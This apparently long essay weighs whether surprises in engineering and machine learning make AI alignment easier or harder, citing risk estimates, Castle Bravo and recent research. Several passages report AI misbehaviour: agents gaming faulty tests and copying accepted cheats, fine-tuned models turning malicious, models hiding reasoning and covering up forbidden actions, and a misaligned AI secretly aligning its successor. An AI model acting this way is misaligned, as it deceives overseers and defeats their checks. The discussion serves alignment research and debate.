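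Bensinger also wrote that people do not yet know much about the alignment problem, and that this supports neither optimism nor confident pessimism, since "no confident view can be justified by a state of uncertainty". He compared the problem to a map with blank regions. Someone who thinks hard and finds no solution may feel that none exists, when the solution may be in a region they did not know was blank. He thought so few people had worked on alignment that nobody should confidently rule out an unexpected line of research solving a large part of it. One reader objected that "the situation appears hopeless, but maybe my model is wrong" amounts to "the situation is hopeless", because everyone already knows that speakers are fallible. That is true of a bare admission of fallibility, but Bensinger's point about neglected research is more specific and could reasonably change someone's estimate.

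Another reader argued that MIRI had bet against neural networks and lost. Bensinger agreed that this was true in two ways. Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to matter much and thought that other methods would reach milestones such as mastering the game of Go. MIRI had also worked on alternatives that it hoped would be easier to align, though it expected this work would probably fail. Yudkowsky's picture of AI therefore contained a large error, but MIRI and Pope disagree about whether that error made alignment harder or easier. MIRI regards neural networks as unusually hard to align, so in its view the error made the task harder, as Yudkowsky's rule predicts. Pope thinks the error made the task easier, because he expects AI systems trained on human writing to be more like people than Yudkowsky supposes.

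The same difficulty limits arguments based on Yudkowsky's record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* disputes the belief that he has an exceptionally good record of thinking about AI. A poor record would be a reason to give his low estimate less weight, but it would not by itself show that the true odds are better.

### Which outcome ignorance favours

Even if nobody knows how AI will turn out, people still have to decide how worried to be. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology this large, in an essay that Alexander accused of the safe uncertainty fallacy. Alexander replied with the example of a hundred-mile alien starship approaching Earth. People would not know what it was going to do, and they would not conclude that it was harmless. But it would be just as strange to be 99 per cent sure that it had come to kill everyone, when the only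 evidence was that nobody knew why it had come.

Treating every unknown as fifty-fifty out of ignorance can imply either a very low or a very high chance of disaster, depending on how the unknowns combine. Suppose the outcome depends on six independent facts, each equally likely to go well or badly. If disaster happens only when all six go badly, its chance is under 2 per cent. If survival requires all six to go well, the chance of disaster is over 98 per cent.

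The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known estimate of the first kind in 2021. He divided one route to disaster by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities (65 per cent).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
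- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use (40 per cent).
- Some misaligned systems seek power in harmful ways (65 per cent).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40 per cent).
- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10.

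Only the third step is directly about how hard alignment is. Raising it from 40 to 95 per cent brings the overall probability to about 12 per cent, so someone could accept most of what Yudkowsky says about the difficulty and still not expect disaster. Raising the fourth and fifth steps to 95 per cent as well gives about 42 per cent, and most of the remaining doubt is about whether anyone builds such systems by 2070. That doubt looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2021. If it is removed, Carlsmith's original figures for the other steps give about 10 per cent.

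Soares replies that disaster can come about in many ways, while survival requires several things to go right. In his view, the world has to be in a state where somebody could use AI to make things safe, researchers have to solve the technical problem well enough and soon enough, and the organization that has the AI has to act well. If each of these conditions had a 50 per cent chance given the others, the chance of survival would be at most 12.5 per cent. This is compatible with Carlsmith's arithmetic. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps in a single route to disaster, so his product is a minimum for the chance of disaster, and any other routes would add to it. Soares listed conditions that he considers necessary for survival, so the product of their probabilities is a maximum for the chance of survival. The dispute is over whether those conditions really are necessary.

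Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity could survive without meeting very demanding conditions. Even assuming that the community working on AI risk would hardly grow and would make no highly surprising discoveries, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent. He thought this should be the default view, since a takeover is "a pretty specific event" and the burden of proof lies with those who are sure of it. He suggested that AI systems trained mostly to predict human text, then a little by reward, might acquire human-like concepts and no great ambitions. Companies, perhaps only to avoid lawsuits, could train some AIs to look for dangers in others, or search hard for inputs that make a system misbehave. If the first roughly human-level systems turned out safe, they might then outnumber any dangerous ones and help to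 contain them.

Karnofsky expected lazy regulation and reckless people even at the best laboratories. But he thought most successful human ventures look like a mess from close up, and that a bed net with large holes can still prevent malaria. A commenter agreed that this should be the default view, but not a strong one. The commenter wrote that the people who introduced social media and processed food showed little foresight about the long-term effects, and that humanity has never controlled where technology takes it. If so, a good future requires more than avoiding catastrophe. The commenter also doubted that anyone could get far by arguing about defaults, and thought the details of alignment mattered much more.

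Some of those details have since become less favourable to Karnofsky's story. He guessed that companies would move towards training AI systems more heavily on the results they achieve, which he considered more dangerous, and the leading companies have done so. He also thought each of the main objections to his picture was less than 50 per cent likely to be right, but together they could still make the picture unlikely. If there were four independent objections, each fatal if right and each with a 40 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all four were wrong would be only 13 per cent, though that is still above the 10 per cent he was defending. Soares disagreed with him about the danger of the first systems, and Karnofsky said he could imagine becoming about 70 per cent confident of Soares's view if he thought about it much more.

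## What engineering and machine learning show about surprises

Past projects offer a way to check these arguments without relying on any particular view of AI. The best-known optimistic theory comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *The Principle of the Hiding Hand* (1967). After studying eleven World Bank projects, he concluded that people underestimate the difficulties ahead and their own ingenuity to about the same degree. In his view, they discover the difficulties only when it is too late to turn back, and then they solve them. One of his examples was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, which pulped bamboo from nearby forests. Some years after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, as it does every few decades. The managers collected bamboo from other parts of the country, imported pulp and began looking for faster-growing plants, and the mill ended up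 with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested the theory on 2,062 projects in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). The projects were of eight kinds, including dams, railways, bridges and power plants. They compared each project's costs and benefits with the original estimates, and counted the hiding hand as benevolent if benefits had exceeded their estimate by a larger proportion than costs had. About 22 per cent of the projects met this condition, and Flyvbjerg and Sunstein concluded that Hirschman had mistaken a special case for the rule.

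In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018), the project management scholar Lavagnon Ika objected to a companion paper in which Flyvbjerg used the same sample. He called the test a straw man, because Hirschman was writing about difficulties and the inventiveness they provoke, and comparing costs and benefits with their estimates measures neither. A project can also fail the test even when its net benefit is higher than planned. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 and return 300, but it costs 130 and returns 360. Its net benefit has risen from 200 to 230, yet it fails because costs overran by 30 per cent and benefits by only 20. The figure of 78 per cent may therefore overstate how often projects disappoint, though probably not by enough for Hirschman's rule to hold.

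These results support the claim that people who propose a project get more bad surprises than good ones, but they are weaker evidence about new technology. Planners who want approval have a motive to understate costs, and costs can triple but cannot fall below zero, so overruns would tend to outweigh savings even if good and bad technical surprises were equally likely. Roads and dams are also old technologies. A project that goes over budget usually still works, and a sample of projects with measurable benefits leaves out those that never worked at all.

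### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), but the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which splits into helium and tritium when it absorbs a neutron. The designers planned for this reaction because tritium fuses readily with deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which they treated as inert. But lithium-7 also produces helium and tritium when a fast enough neutron hits it, and releases another neutron. The bomb therefore made much more tritium than expected. The extra fusion produced more fast neutrons, and these split more of the uranium around the fuel, which added energy and fallout. According to Richard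 Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995), the Los Alamos group that measured the lithium reactions used a technique that missed the lithium-7 reaction.

Fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and the Americans took two to three days to evacuate the people there. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The wind was part of the cause, but planners had also based the safety arrangements on a much smaller explosion.

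If the aim was to get the most energy from a given amount of fuel, this was a good surprise, close to the rocket that goes twice as high on half the fuel, which Yudkowsky considers so unlikely. The same test series also included an ordinary bad surprise. Five weeks later, a bomb called Koon, from the rival laboratory at Livermore, yielded about 0.11 megatons instead of the expected 1. Koon failed as a weapon but did far less harm than Bravo.

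A surprise can be about power, meaning how much a system can do, or about control, meaning how well people can get it to do what they intend and nothing else. Yudkowsky's imaginary lucky rocket combines the two, since it both goes higher and is easier to steer. The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows that a system can be more powerful than expected without being easier to control, and that the extra power can do harm when the safeguards depend on a forecast of how much there will be.

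An unexpected gain in AI capability leaves less time to work on alignment and makes any remaining flaw more dangerous. It can also help with control, because a more capable AI may better understand what people are asking for. So evidence that AI is easier to build than experts thought does not show whether it is also easier to align.

### When machine learning was easier than expected

Many surprises in machine learning have been pleasant for people trying to build capable systems. Shah's example in his exchange with Vaniver was OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019. In Dota, two teams of five fight over a map that each side only partly sees. People had listed many abilities that a winning program would need, such as planning at several levels, guessing what the other team was doing out of sight, coordinating with teammates and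 understanding cause and effect. It seemed very unlikely that one algorithm would have them all.

Shah understood that even OpenAI, the most hopeful of all, had expected to need a special method for planning in layers. But a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm was enough, combined with small rewards for intermediate progress and random variations in the game during training. The listed abilities were necessary, or at least useful, but nobody had to design each one separately. This surprised the builders as well as the sceptics, and it counts against any general rule that a long list of requirements is harder to meet than it looks.

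Yudkowsky was surprised in the same direction. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he called it "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalize, and how fast such systems improve with more computing power. He had expected rapid progress to depend on an AI redesigning itself. He saw a possible advantage in being wrong, since people might spend a while with AI somewhat above human level before any runaway self-improvement began, but he was not sure this would help. He therefore treated an error about power as mostly bad news for control, as the designers of Bravo might have.

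Pope argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that rockets are a poor guide to machine learning. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a neural network and lose little performance. They can fine-tune a network on several tasks, record how its weights (the numbers it has learned) change for each, and add those changes together to get a network that is good at several of the tasks at once. They can also join parts of different networks without retraining, or double a network's size and change nothing else. Doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks in this way would cause an explosion. If Pope is right, the argument that mistakes spoil a finely tuned design is much weaker for neural networks, because they are less finely tuned.

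Pope also found a checkable forecast of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had doubted that Christiano's complicated alignment scheme would work on the first try with only six months of extra work. He said that in a world where it did, GANs would also have worked on the first try, because that world would have a much lower "general Murphy parameter" than ours. GANs, or generative adversarial networks, are a method in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and they have a reputation for being hard to get working. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, reported that they did work on the first try, in less than a day. Yudkowsky had chosen the example himself to show how often things go wrong, which makes his error more telling than one in an example chosen by a critic.

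The obvious objection is that this evidence concerns capability. A network that still recognizes images after someone has rearranged its layers is robust at the task researchers measure, but it may be equally robust in pursuing a goal that nobody wanted. Pope answers that machine learning and the alignment of machine-learning systems are clearly related, and that Yudkowsky brought up GANs in an argument about alignment because he thought so too. That seems a fair answer to Yudkowsky's use of the example. The networks' robustness makes failure from fragility alone less likely, but it doesn't show that researchers can tell which goal a network has learned.

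### Surprises in alignment itself

By late 2025 AI systems were following their makers' intentions well enough that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most of them "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he wrote that if he had to choose between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after much further reflection, he would probably choose what Claude would want. He still expected alignment to get much harder.

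At the start of 2024 Hubinger had given probabilities for three ways in which training might produce a catastrophically misaligned AI. He revisited them in the 2025 post:

- Learning to predict text might be enough to produce an AI with dangerous goals of its own. He had put this at 5 to 10 per cent and lowered it to between 1 and 5, because scaling had gone on without it happening.
- Further training by reward might bring out a malicious character from among the many that an AI has learned to imitate. He had put this at 10 to 15 per cent. It had happened in milder forms, but the bad characters were easy to catch, since they wrote out their plans in plain words.
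- Heavy training on long tasks in the world, such as running a company, might favour AIs that seek resources and power. He had put this at 20 to 25 per cent, and thought it remained the most worrying because developers had hardly begun such training.

The good surprise was therefore fairly small by his own reckoning, since he had never expected most of the danger to come from text prediction, and the conditions for the danger that worried him most had not yet arisen. One commenter saw a larger surprise, arguing that older pessimists had wrongly predicted that AI would pass through the human range almost at once and would behave like a ruthless optimizer. Another commenter, who argued much as Yudkowsky does, estimated that Claude 3 Opus had come "not more than one millionth" of the way towards having wishes that would turn out, on reflection, as good as a median human's. If AIs turn bad only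 above some level of ability, as Yudkowsky fears, good behaviour below that level hardly counts against his forecast, though it can't count as support for it either.

Earlier in 2025, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had neither requested nor been told about. When they then asked it unrelated questions chosen to bring out its attitudes, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. For example, it praised the enslavement of humans by AI and gave dangerous advice. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class. Before publication, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results, and those researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

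This looks like the kind of surprise Yudkowsky warns about, in which a small change does unexpected and widespread damage. He said at the time that he would not have predicted it, but he thought it might be the best AI news of the year so far. If training an AI to write bad code also makes it malicious, then its good qualities may be linked too, and training it on some of them might also instill others. The same result can be a bad surprise for a company fine-tuning its product and a good one for alignment theory, so anyone who tries to settle Yudkowsky's claim by counting surprises has to decide how to count it.

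*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports both kinds of surprise in one set of experiments on groups of AI agents (AI systems that use tools and act with little supervision). Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and forbade them to cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated anyway. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it.

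Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the shared record as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too. As Vaid had predicted, acceptance drove the copying. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. These results count against expecting an agent that behaves well alone to behave well in a group, or expecting that catching a cheat will contain it.

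Some of the other results were encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if the system had not yet accepted the cheat. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

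Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, has also disappointed in one respect and done better than expected in another. In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky forecast that Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, would get "far too little done far too late". He imagined researchers admiring a pattern in layer 47 when they needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the team at Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, has moved away from its long-standing aim of understanding a network's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

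So far this is what Yudkowsky expected, and it disappointed the researchers who had hoped for a full explanation. But Lindsey also reports that translating a network's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools. These address Yudkowsky's question about plotting much more directly than a picture of layer 47 does, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Meanwhile, an easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes out, is weakening. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so models may less often reveal bad intentions in plain words, as Hubinger's bad characters did. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

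*Alignment is not solved* describes a team that spent much of 2025 looking for ways to oversee AI on hard tasks with no clear right answer. The team made little progress and does not really know why.

These findings are mixed, and they are not a random sample of past surprises. They give little support to a rule that errors in our understanding of AI nearly always make alignment harder, and no more to the hope that such errors will mostly help, particularly since the encouraging results come from systems that people can still check.

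### What a second attempt is worth

SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit. On the third flight, in August 2008, a new engine kept producing slight thrust after shutdown, and the lower stage ran into the upper one. Ground tests had not revealed this thrust because air pressure at sea level masked it. The engineers lengthened the pause between shutdown and separation, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later.

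Engineers who can try again keep the good surprises and correct the bad ones, so they can succeed even if most of their surprises are bad. Hirschman's paper mill survived for the same reason, since its managers had time to find more bamboo when theirs died. In June 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that nearly all the danger in alignment comes from not being able to try again. People have to succeed on what he calls the first critical try, the first attempt at which failure would kill everyone and so could not be corrected. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would learn within a century which ideas work.

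Yudkowsky accepted that people can learn from weaker systems, but he expected many of the worst problems to stay hidden until AI was more capable, much as the Falcon's extra thrust stayed hidden on the ground. One is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive the people training it. With no other information, he guessed that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after this kind of deception did.

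Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was conflating two claims. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. They can build small versions of the problem, see which methods fail and improve them, as in other research. But he thought nothing forces them to do so, since a company can build a powerful AI without having solved the problem. In his view, this makes the task much harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

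How much earlier failures help depends on what share of the fatal flaws they reveal. Suppose there are ten such flaws, and testing finds and removes each with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that none is left is about 35 per cent. If the probability for each flaw is 99 per cent, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. But if five of the ten cannot show up in any early test, and each of those has an even chance of being absent for some other reason, the chance that none is left is at most about 3 per cent, however good the testing is. The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano is largely about how many flaws early tests cannot reveal. Hubinger hopes to reduce that number with "model organisms", AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it before it arises naturally.

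The commenter on Hubinger's post who was more hopeful than Hubinger sided with Christiano and went further. The commenter argued that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and still be all right, as when engineers learn from a fallen bridge. On this view, no single new AI will be far enough ahead to take over, and each aligned AI can help supervise the next, which will be only slightly smarter.

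Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, that it might well work, and that no single new AI was likely to be able to take over directly. But developers will probably use each AI to help design its successor, and a misaligned AI could quietly align its successor to itself and leave any takeover to a later generation. The critical try might then be an ordinary research project that seemed to have succeeded.
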